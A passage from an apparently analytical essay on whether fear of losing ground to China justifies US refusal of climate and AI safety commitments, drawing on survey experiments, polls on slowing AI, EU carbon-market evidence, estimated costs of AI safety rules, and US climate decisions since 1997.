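Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American adults how much fossil fuel the United States should use in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100 (use much more) to 100 (use much less). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady, 64 when they cut it a little and just over 70 when they cut it a lot. When other countries burned more, the average stayed close to 53. Some people wanted the United States to burn more as well, but about as many wanted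 it to burn less to compensate.

The sample contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but both parties showed the same pattern. Respondents also supported economic sanctions against polluters, especially those that had broken a treaty. So people may dislike retaliating with more pollution but still support the kind of enforcement, such as tariffs, that a deal between fierce rivals would need.

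An experiment by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found a larger negative effect. They surveyed about 1,200 people in each of two countries, the United States and India. Some of the Americans read that their country produced only a fifth of the world's carbon emissions and couldn't solve the problem alone. Support for acting alone was 60% in this group, compared with 72% among the other Americans, according to Takemura in *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action*. In India, support fell from 60% to 58%. The 12-point drop in the United States is substantial, though a majority still supported acting alone. These participants read that acting alone would be futile, not that a rival would gain power.

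For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. They gave randomly assigned groups different information about coal use at home and abroad, then asked everyone to choose between pairs of hypothetical climate agreements. In one comparison, news that Britain was burning more coal reduced support for the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but support stayed above 75%. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal were more eager to include China in an agreement, and there was some evidence that they also wanted the agreement to be legally stronger. Chinese respondents barely reacted to what other countries did.

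These results are less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Respondents had to choose between two agreements and couldn't reject both, so the experiment is better at measuring which kind of agreement they prefer than whether they want one at all. Cutting coal use also cleans the local air, which is a reason to do it whatever other countries do. Most of the Chinese respondents who saw figures showing a rise in their country's coal use misread them, although excluding these respondents did not change the results much.

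Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, surveyed both countries again and found an asymmetry similar to that in the 708-person study. News of cuts abroad increased support for further action at home, while news of increases reduced it only in some cases, depending on which country was responsible and how the respondent's own country had behaved.

Voters seem to care more about what other countries do when the policy is a tax. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom whether they approved of a carbon tax. Approval was 53% if their country would introduce it alone and 59% if other major economies would do the same. According to LSE's *Does international action affect domestic public opinion on climate change policy*,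 Beiser-McGrath also found that people in two countries would accept a higher carbon tax only if other industrialized countries had one too.

Six points is a small effect, but with support at 53% it could decide a referendum. The cost to households mattered more. In a second experiment, which also included Americans, Bechtel and colleagues found that raising a policy's domestic cost from low to high reduced support by 17 points. The two experiments measured support differently, so the comparison is rough.

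The second experiment also provides some indirect evidence about relative gains. Respondents preferred policies that cost other countries less, whereas people who want their country to get ahead should prefer the opposite. Their aversion to foreign costs was about a third as strong as their aversion to costs at home. However, the question was about "other major economies" in general, and people might feel differently about China. The other climate experiments tested how people react to foreign pollution or inaction. Participants were not told that China would overtake American industry, so these experiments are better evidence about free riding than about the fear of losing power.

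Governments often promise to do more if others do, which is the strategy that follows from the emissions game in the previous section for a state that refuses to cut alone. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023), Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger tested such promises in three experiments across ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious policy. A conditional offer may still work in a negotiation between governments, but it doesn't seem to help the government receiving it win over its own public.

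### Polls on slowing AI

Randomized tests of the China argument are scarcer for AI than for climate. A poll by America's New Majority Project is a fairly weak substitute. It asked Americans about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The share who wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points. The poll had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they guessed the question's purpose.

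Other pollsters have each asked about the trade-off only once. Gallup asked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology. Balara (2025) reported on a Fox News poll of registered voters. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, and Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarized a Politico poll.

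| Source | Trade-off in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Swartz | Regulate AI more strictly, even if the lead may pass to China | Majority for stricter regulation |
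| America's New Majority Project | Limit AI development or speed it up, after considering the threat of Chinese dominance | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |
| Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

Support for caution tends to be lower when the question puts more emphasis on the danger of losing. Gallup's question didn't mention China. Fox's did, but respondents could choose the careful approach without accepting that the United States would fall behind. Politico asked explicitly about falling behind, and opinion was split even though 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents could have taken "a real possibility" to mean 1% or 50%. The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

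AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) demonstrates this more clearly, because the same 1,007 likely voters answered several versions of the choice. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. When the choice was between safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose a ban, but 63% chose a ban when the only alternative was no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and a group opposed to regulation could easily publish only the questions that suited it.

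Pollsters get different answers again when they ask how important American leadership is without requiring a choice. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a June 2026 survey that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% considered it not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey that found stronger support for leadership, especially among people familiar with AI.

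Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on an Associated Press–NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

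The parties seem to disagree more about the race than about safety rules. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought American leadership was important. On Gallup's question, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in seven countries including China, likewise found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI, but seeing AI as a high risk did. A politician who wants to turn Republicans against a safety rule might therefore do better by talking about China than by attacking the rule.

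The trade-off questions also assume a US lead in AI, which many Americans don't think exists. Pew found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead might expect stricter rules to put the United States further behind, or might think there is no lead to protect.

None of the questions, as summarized, specifies how far the country would fall behind or for how long. These polls measure a general preference between caution and speed and provide little evidence about how much power people would give up for how much safety.

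### From respondents to governments

Public demands for reciprocity are unlikely to explain much of the US refusal to make climate and AI safety commitments. If voters' resentment of China were the main obstacle to climate policy, American governments should have been free to act for most of the past two decades, yet the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. Trump has rejected a slowdown in AI even though 67% of adults in the Associated Press–NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling the technology.

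Bernauer thinks that governments mostly do what voters want, and that many could be more ambitious on climate. Steffen Kallbekken, a climate researcher in Oslo, objected in Takemura's article that policy also depends on support from industry, which the experiment didn't measure. Companies care a lot about facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors. This fits the previous section's case of an industry that blocks a cut that would benefit its country. Supporting a policy is also easy in a survey, where nobody has to pay for it or give up another priority.

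Surveys in China are even harder to connect to policy. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, and respondents may be reluctant to criticize their government. Chinese respondents' indifference to foreign coal use suggests the public wouldn't push Beijing to retaliate against American inaction, but it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an American offer.

Players in the laboratory race risked a few pounds and decided alone, within two minutes. Governments have years to decide and intelligence agencies to inform them, and they face pressure from companies lobbying them and generals warning about the enemy. The share of Unsafe choices in the game therefore doesn't help predict how often governments would take risks. The tendency to copy a reckless opponent is more likely to carry over to governments because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but researchers would have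 to test this on people who make such decisions.

Role-playing games come somewhat closer to the way governments work. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Races between the teams tended to be destabilizing. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. The evidence is the facilitators' observations, without a controlled comparison, and the designers had to decide in advance how dangerous advanced AI would be.

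## The measured cost of acting alone

Participants in the climate experiments reacted to costs researchers described to them, but economists have also measured what happened to real companies when one group of countries priced carbon and most of their competitors did not. The best-studied case is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. The EU caps total emissions from about 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries and issues permits for that amount. A plant must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies can trade permits, so the market sets the carbon price.

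### What carbon pricing did to European companies

Emissions from these plants fell after 2005, but Europe also went through a deep recession, and its industry was already becoming more efficient. To isolate the effect of the carbon price, economists pair each regulated company with a similar unregulated one and compare how their emissions changed. The EU's rules make such pairs easier to find because they cover many plants only above a certain size. A factory that burns fuel needs permits if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, while a slightly smaller one nearby may need none. If the regulated factory's emissions fall by 20% and the smaller one's by 8%, economists attribute the 12-point difference to the carbon price.

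This method can miss costs that fall on both twins. If a carbon price raises electricity prices for everyone and both factories lose sales, for example, the comparison shows no effect. The method can also exaggerate the damage, because the unregulated twin may take customers from the regulated one, which widens the gap between them.

Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans used this approach in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (2022) and estimated that the system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. The emissions data came from four countries and the company accounts from 31. Regulated companies' revenues rose by 15% and their fixed assets by 8% relative to their twins, with no significant change in profits or employment. An earlier version of the work, summarized in OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental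 impacts*, estimated that the system raised employment by 2%. The margin of error makes a job loss of more than about 2% unlikely.

The French evidence is similar but less precise. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) estimated that French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14% in the first trading phase (2005–2007) and 16% in the second (2008–2012). They detected no loss of jobs or of value added, which is a company's output minus the materials and services it buys. But their estimate for value added in the first phase was a 5% loss, and the margin of error included a loss of about a fifth, so the failure to detect a loss is less reassuring here than in the Europe-wide study. The regulated companies also seem to have invested more, mostly in cleaner equipment.

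Permits were cheap in those years, selling for around €30 at their peaks and much less most of the time, and manufacturers received most of theirs free. By the early 2020s the price was about €80, and the OECD's *What are the economic and environmental effects of the European Union* (2023) cautioned that the findings might not hold at that price.

More recent studies cover a 2017 reform that raised the price from €5 to €30, and their findings conflict. *The Labor Market Effects of Carbon Pricing* (Fuster, Kabas and colleagues, 2026) compares about 16,000 Dutch workers at regulated companies with the same number elsewhere. On average, those at regulated companies lost neither jobs nor pay. But wages grew more slowly at companies that had too few free permits to cover their emissions. Engineers and scientists got raises, probably because they knew how to cut energy use. IESEG's *How the EU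 Emissions Trading System is reshaping the workforce* describes a study of 2,337 European companies, in which the regulated ones were more likely to downsize after 2017.

The most pessimistic estimate comes from Schroeder's *Employment effects of EU-ETS prices*, a European Central Bank working paper. Schroeder looked at employment across whole countries, which captures effects that a comparison of twins would miss, and estimated that an unexpected 1% rise in the carbon price reduces employment by about 0.2% after a year and a half. This can't be right for large increases, because the rise from €5 to €30 would then have destroyed about 30% of jobs, which didn't happen. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Schroeder also found that the losses were concentrated in countries where free permits covered less of the emissions, so some of the mild results from the early years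 probably reflect the free permits the EU gave its industry.

### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that a well-designed environmental rule pushes companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that these can cover the cost of complying. This could explain why a company's revenue would rise after its government made pollution expensive. Under the rival pollution haven hypothesis, production moves to countries with weaker rules.

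The Porter hypothesis combines two claims, and the evidence is much better for the more modest one, that regulation leads to innovation. The OECD cites an estimate that the carbon market increased low-carbon innovation by 30% among regulated companies. The bolder claim is that this innovation leaves companies better off than they would have been without the regulation. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues consider their revenue figures consistent with this claim, but part of the gain may have come from electricity companies raising their prices to reflect the value of permits they had received for free.

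Abiri's argument that good rules rarely slow technology down relies partly on a 2017 research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato. They concluded that environmental rules do some short-run harm to trade, employment and productivity, mainly in energy-intensive industries, but that this harm is small compared with the effects of factors such as transport costs and the quality of local workers. They also found that the rules encourage clean innovation, though not enough to offset what companies spend on complying. This supports the view that acting alone has a small economic cost, but not that it has none.

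### How much pollution moves abroad

Economists express carbon leakage as a percentage of the domestic cut. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 as a result, leakage is 20%. A unilateral policy still lowers global emissions unless leakage reaches 100%.

| Source | Evidence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 modelling studies | −8% to 90%, average 27% |
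| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Trade in manufactured goods, 49 countries, 2000–2020 | Median 3%, average 14% |
| *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* | Cement and steel, 140 countries | About 13% |

The modelling figures come from a review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*. Leakage can be negative if clean technology spreads to other countries. The other two estimates are based on observed trade. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, by Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), the average is far above the median because leakage is high in a few sectors, such as basic metals, and in small open economies. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* describes its cement and steel estimate as a rough calculation.

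Models usually predict more leakage than economists later observe, partly because the modeled policies differ from the real ones. A model can include a high carbon price with no protection for industry, whereas Europe's price was low for years and came with free permits. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, attributes the limited evidence of leakage so far to the low price and free permits, and adds that factories are hard to move. Models also include effects that barely show up in trade data. For example, if Europe burns less oil, the world price drops and other countries burn more.

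Trade data may also understate slow relocation. Chen and colleagues pooled the observational studies and found no significant effect of carbon markets on trade in goods, but a clear tendency for companies to invest outside the regulated area. A steelmaker may keep its old furnace running in Germany for twenty years and build the next one in Turkey. Such relocation matters more for the rivalry argument than for the climate, because the argument is about which countries will have the industry later.

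Leakage also depends on who else joins. In one model that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the leakage caused by lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort.

### The border carbon charge

If China doesn't join, the EU can still charge for the carbon in what it imports. If making a tonne of steel costs €600 and emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a carbon price of €80 per tonne adds €160 for a European producer that has to buy all its permits. A foreign producer with no carbon price can sell for €600, but the border charge adds €160, so both cost €760 in Europe. If the exporter's own government had already charged €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would deduct €40 and owe €120. This gives a foreign government a reason to set its own carbon price, since it would then keep money that otherwise goes to the EU.

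The charge does not help European steelmakers selling in Brazil, who still bear the extra €160 while their competitors do not. According to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*, the EU has imposed the charge since January 2026 without a rebate for exporters, although the European Commission announced plans in 2025 to reduce the risk of leakage through exports.

The EU is phasing the charge in as it withdraws free permits. Under the schedule it adopted in 2023, the charge covers only 2.5% of the relevant emissions in 2026 and all of them from 2034. The importer in the example would owe roughly €4 this year, and the European producer, which still gets nearly all its permits free, would pay about the same. The cap is also tightening. Dellatte notes in *The EU ETS at a Crossroads* that the EU aims to bring emissions under the system 62% below their 2005 level by 2030.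 The border charge won't be fully tested until the 2030s, when permits are scarce and no longer free. For now, the evidence that it works comes from models. Results from the two models in *Climate Protection Scenarios until 2050 Considering CO2 Price Differences and Carbon Leakage* (2025) suggest that an effective charge could play a significant role in preventing leakage.

### What safety rules would cost an AI company

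Safety rules for frontier AI are too recent for twenty years of company accounts, so estimates of their cost depend on arithmetic. The blogger Scott Alexander set out one such calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. It has six steps:

1. The United States has ten times as much compute as China, mainly because of better chips and limits on exporting them. This is worth a lead of one to two years.
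2. The quality of a model depends mostly on compute, because improvements in method soon spread from one country to the other.
3. The rules in question resemble recent bills in California and New York. The largest companies must publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.
4. The tests would cost about $25 million. Alexander based this on the budgets of two non-profit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year.
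5. Training the next big model will cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing adds at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%.
6. A later round of rules, with outside auditors and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less of it, and the American advantage in compute falls from 10 times to 9.8 times.

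That loss is easier to judge in time than in compute. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth T months, a rule that multiplies the cost of training by m shortens the lead by T × log₁₀(m) months. If T is 24 months, Alexander's 2% comes to about six days.

Some of the inputs could be badly wrong. The training bill is a guess about a future model, and if a run cost only $1 billion, the same $250 million of testing and related costs would add 25%. Alexander also considers that there may eventually be ten rules that each add 10%, which would double the cost. Some rules would also impose delays that more money couldn't make up. The table shows how much each case would shorten a nine-month lead, the upper end of David Sacks's estimate, and a two-year lead, the upper end of Alexander's.

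| Effect of the rule | Lost from a 9-month lead | Lost from a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs 2% more | 2 days | 6 days |
| Training costs 25% more | 0.9 months | 2.3 months |
| Training costs twice as much | 2.7 months | 7.2 months |
| Every release comes 3 months late | 3 months | 3 months |
| Three models in a row each wait 3 months before work on the next can begin | 9 months | 9 months |

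Extra costs take the same share of any lead, so even doubling costs leaves 70% of it. Delays take a fixed amount of time, so they are much more serious for a country that is only slightly ahead. The type of delay matters too. If a company has to hold back a finished model for three months, it can still train the next one and use the finished one in its own research. It loses sales but might not lose any of its technical lead. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next model, the delays add up, and three three-month delays would eliminate a nine-month lead.

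Approval can be slow. Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months, though most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks. Abiri also points to American drug regulation, where clearer procedures and more staff cut the median review from 26.6 months to 9.9, which is still longer than Sacks's estimate of the entire American lead. Anyone who proposes licensing AI models like medicines should explain why the process would be much faster.

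Alexander's calculation also leaves out rules on the people who use AI. He thinks these could do more damage, citing a Colorado law that requires institutions using AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. A company spending billions on training can easily absorb a fixed cost, but a small clinic might give up on AI, and China hopes to win by adopting AI faster. Banking offers some support for this worry. Abiri writes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

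Safety rules could even lengthen the American lead over China. California's law makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model would speed China up far more than a testing rule would slow the United States down. Alexander also compares safety rules with selling China advanced American chips, which by one projection would shrink the American compute advantage to about twofold. If that projection is even roughly right, a politician who opposes safety testing for fear of China but supports the chip sales has the priorities backwards.

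### How long the lead lasts

The American lead has shrunk since the early days of chatbots. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, called the best Chinese alternative to ChatGPT "simply subpar" and argued that the United States could afford regulation even if it stifled innovation. By February 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Abiri, the best American model was 1.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The gap had been 9.3% thirteen months earlier. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year.

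These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up. When two models both approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder work. Votes on chatbot answers are also a poor measure of skills such as finding flaws in software. The figures are nearly two years old, which is a long time in AI. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is more recent and measures the gap in time, which is more useful here. But it is one person's judgement, and he is not neutral about regulation.

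Still, a lead of six to nine months is hard to reconcile with Alexander's first step, in which ten times the compute is worth one to two years. Perhaps methods spread so quickly that compute gives less of a lead than he assumed. DeepSeek, for example, quickly matched OpenAI's o1. Training also keeps getting cheaper for later developers. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of reaching the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, dropped from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

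Abiri concludes that it makes little sense to accept permanent risks for an advantage that lasts months. But a short lead is also easier to lose, so it strengthens the rivalry argument's first premise, at least for rules that cause delay, while weakening the third. A country seven months ahead could lose its lead through one badly designed licensing law. It could also regain the lead fairly quickly, for the same reason that its rival caught up. The exception would be a contest where a few months at the right moment decide the outcome, as in the scenario where AI systems begin to improve themselves.

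### Pauses, steep cuts and Europe

Defenders of the rivalry argument can accept these numbers but reply that they come from modest rules. Companies make the cheapest emissions cuts first, so the cost of the first 10% is a poor guide to the cost of the last 10%. Fuster and colleagues note that most carbon prices are still below the level needed for net-zero targets. In AI, the gap between current rules and more ambitious proposals is even wider. If the United States stopped development for a year while China carried on, a US lead of six to nine months would become a deficit of three to six months, unless Chinese progress also slowed for lack of American models to learn from.

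This reply is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the European data. But it is an objection to drastic action taken alone, which few people propose. Alexander points out that even Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, mainly wants a treaty that includes China. Politicians have used the argument against far milder measures. The arithmetic is a good answer to the claim that publishing a safety policy would give China the lead in AI.

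Critics of regulation also point to Europe, which has strict rules on privacy, competition and AI but no technology company as large as Google or Nvidia. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri summarizes, accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small companies, but blames Europe's weakness in technology mostly on shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

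The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Those laws can't have caused a gap that existed before them, but they may have widened it. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps probably had little value, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss.

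Bradford's list also supports part of the critics' case, since bankruptcy law and job protection are regulation too. A European founder who can't easily dismiss staff, or who faces years of debt after a failure, has good reason to blame the rules. But we can learn very little from hiring and insolvency rules about what it would cost the United States to make a handful of very rich companies test their models for dangerous abilities.

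## US climate and energy decisions since 1997

American politicians expected climate rules to cost far more than economists later measured in Europe. In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emissions limits, the Senate spent two hours debating what kind of treaty the United States should sign. Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, cited a trade union estimate that the treaty would destroy 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, spoke of losing 600,000 a year. Hagel also added to the record an article by the former congressman Jack Kemp, which put the likely loss at 250,000. These figures all appear in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). They were too far apart to be much use to senators, and the Clinton administration had just given up on producing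 its own estimate. The Senate then voted 95–0 for a resolution by Hagel and Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat.

### The Byrd–Hagel conditions

In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate said the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting "specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The resolution wasn't binding, but treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limit for China, but he never submitted it for a vote.

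China could have met the first condition by accepting a target. The second condition does not concern reciprocity, so a senator could use it to reject even a treaty that bound China as tightly as the United States.

Byrd seems to have meant the first condition seriously. He thought people were probably warming the climate and that the evidence justified acting. He said developing countries could start with fairly modest commitments and that their targets should depend on how developed they were. Hagel called the need for the treaty "questionable", opposed any trading of emissions permits and worried about United Nations officials shutting down American companies. A Chinese target would not have resolved any of Hagel's objections. John Kerry, who supported the resolution, described its sponsors as a "strange hybrid" that included senators who wanted no treaty at all. The unanimous vote is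 therefore poor evidence that 95 senators were worried about China.

Senators mostly feared losing jobs to cheaper competitors and resented what Byrd called a "free pass" for developing countries. They weren't worried about China in particular. The resolution lists it alongside Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, an American ally. Byrd did single out China's growing use of coal, but Hagel's example of a country that might attract American factories was Mexico. Hardly anyone mentioned national power, apart from Hagel's concern about how a treaty would affect the military's use of fuel.

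Ford claimed that developing countries would make up for every tonne of emissions that rich countries cut, "and then some". If he meant that the cuts would cause the increases, he was predicting carbon leakage of more than 100%, far above what economists later found in trade data. If he meant that China's emissions would grow anyway, he was right, but that growth would not have cancelled the benefit of an American cut.

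The Byrd-Hagel resolution would probably have passed even if China had not been among the exempt countries. India, Mexico and other developing countries would still have been exempt, and the same American interests would have objected. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), the witnesses at its hearings included the main trade union federation, the National Association of Manufacturers and a state farm bureau. Senators Byrd and Ford both came from coal states.

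### Bush's letter on Kyoto

President George W. Bush repeated both conditions when he rejected Kyoto in March 2001. He wrote in his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (Bush, 2001) that the treaty exempted 80% of the world, "including major population centers such as China and India", and would seriously harm the economy.

Most of the letter, however, is about domestic power plants. Bush had promised during the 2000 campaign to limit their carbon dioxide emissions, and in the letter he dropped that promise. He cited an Energy Department analysis which found that such limits would shift electricity generation from coal to gas and raise prices. He also pointed to energy shortages in California, gaps in climate science and the lack of affordable ways to capture carbon. China's exemption under Kyoto was already nearly three years old when Bush made the promise, so it can't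 explain why he broke it. Electricity prices and the interests of the coal industry are more plausible explanations.

China may have mattered more to the decision on Kyoto itself. In remarks three months later, Bush accepted that the United States had a responsibility to reduce its emissions, but complained that China, the second-largest emitter, was "entirely exempted". A Chinese target would have removed that objection. But Kyoto would have required the United States to emit less than it had in 1990, which Bush would have struggled to achieve because he wouldn't limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He would probably have rejected the treaty anyway, but would have found the decision harder to justify.

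### Leaving Paris and the climate convention

The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed much of the original complaint, because every country now sets its own target. China's target was for its emissions to stop rising by about 2030. When Trump announced the first American withdrawal on 1 June 2017, he said this let China do whatever it wanted for 13 years. He also said that the agreement allowed China to build hundreds of coal plants while the United States could not build any, though he called the agreement "non-binding" in the same speech. PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, rated the coal claim false because the agreement never mentions coal and forces neither country to do anything.

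Trump also said that foreign lobbyists wanted the United States to stay in the agreement to give their own countries "an economic edge". This argument about relative gains is closer to the rivalry argument than anything in Bush's letter. But he directed it at American allies as well as China, complaining that the countries asking him to stay had cost America trillions through trade and underpaid for their own defence.

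Much of the speech had little to do with what China might do. Trump said that he loved coal miners, that he had promised voters he would leave or renegotiate bad deals, and that payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, were a waste of money. He also said that the agreement would lower temperatures in 2100 by only 0.2°C even if every country complied fully. Someone who believes that has little reason to want China to comply. Trump offered to negotiate a fairer deal but didn't say what he wanted from Beijing, and no serious renegotiation followed.

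That afternoon, the White House aide Paul Teller emailed the speech to supporters and thanked them for helping to "flood the zone with public support". One recipient, Myron Ebell (2017), forwarded the message. He campaigned against climate rules at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The email is evidence that the White House and outside campaigners coordinated their publicity, but it doesn't establish who persuaded whom to leave the Paris Agreement.

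Trump said in January 2025 that China was polluting "with impunity", but the order he was signing at the time, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025), doesn't include that complaint. His stated reasons in the order are that such agreements could stifle the economy and send taxpayers' money to countries that don't need or deserve it. The order also doesn't offer to rejoin on better terms.

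A year later, Trump ordered the United States out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying both Kyoto and Paris. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not mention China or give any reason specific to the climate. It lists the convention among 66 bodies, including the International Cotton Advisory Committee. According to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House objected that many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies" and global governance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by The Energy Mix, complained of waste and threats to American sovereignty.

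The US exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), so the United States is still formally a member. The convention itself set only a non-binding emissions target for the year 2000, so leaving it doesn't save American companies any compliance costs. The first premise of the rivalry argument therefore doesn't hold here, and it's hard to see how China could have caused the decision. Trump would probably have left the Paris Agreement even without the rivalry with China, especially the second time, when he was repeating his own earlier decision after President Biden had reversed it.

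### Electricity for AI

Until 2024, American politicians who cited China in climate debates talked mostly about factories and jobs. Trump's second administration added the argument that the United States needs fossil fuels to power AI. At his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025, Doug Burgum, now the interior secretary, said, "Without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China." Baseload means power plants that can run around the clock. According to Fortune (2025), Senator Mazie Hirono replied that military leaders had described global warming as a security threat in its own right.

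The new argument is closer to the rivalry argument defined at the start, because it concerns power between states and not just steelmakers' profits. Burgum has taken it furthest. He told reporters at a gas industry conference in Italy that "the real existential threat right now is not a degree of climate change" but that "we could lose the AI arms race if we don't have enough power". E&E News' *Burgum* also quotes him as saying that winning that race would save the planet. Climate Power's *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race* quotes him on another occasion naming two existential threats, an Iranian nuclear weapon and defeat in AI.

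Burgum asserts the fourth premise, that losing the lead is worse than the harm a rule would prevent. But he compares all of global warming with losing the whole AI race, and no single energy decision determines either. The relevant comparison is between the extra emissions from a particular power plant and the difference that plant makes to American AI.

Several policies followed the same reasoning. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared a national energy emergency. Eco-Business' *Trump commits the US to more fossil fuel production* quotes the order as calling the expansion of energy infrastructure "an immediate and pressing priority" for national and economic security. In May 2025, the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open about a week before its planned closure, and it later renewed the order. In its AI Action Plan that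 July, the White House wrote that American energy capacity had stagnated while China rapidly built up its grid. It promised to reject "radical climate dogma" and called for keeping existing power plants from closing early and building more nuclear and geothermal plants.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, and would use between 325 and 580 a year by 2028. Their annual use would therefore grow by an average of 30 to 81 terawatt-hours each year. At the American average of about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year's growth would add roughly 11 to 30 million tonnes to annual emissions.

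US greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to a UN report covered in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight* (2026). The UN's researchers attributed the increase to higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. On the rough estimate above, AI accounts for less than a quarter of the increase, though its share would be larger if coal plants met most of the new demand.

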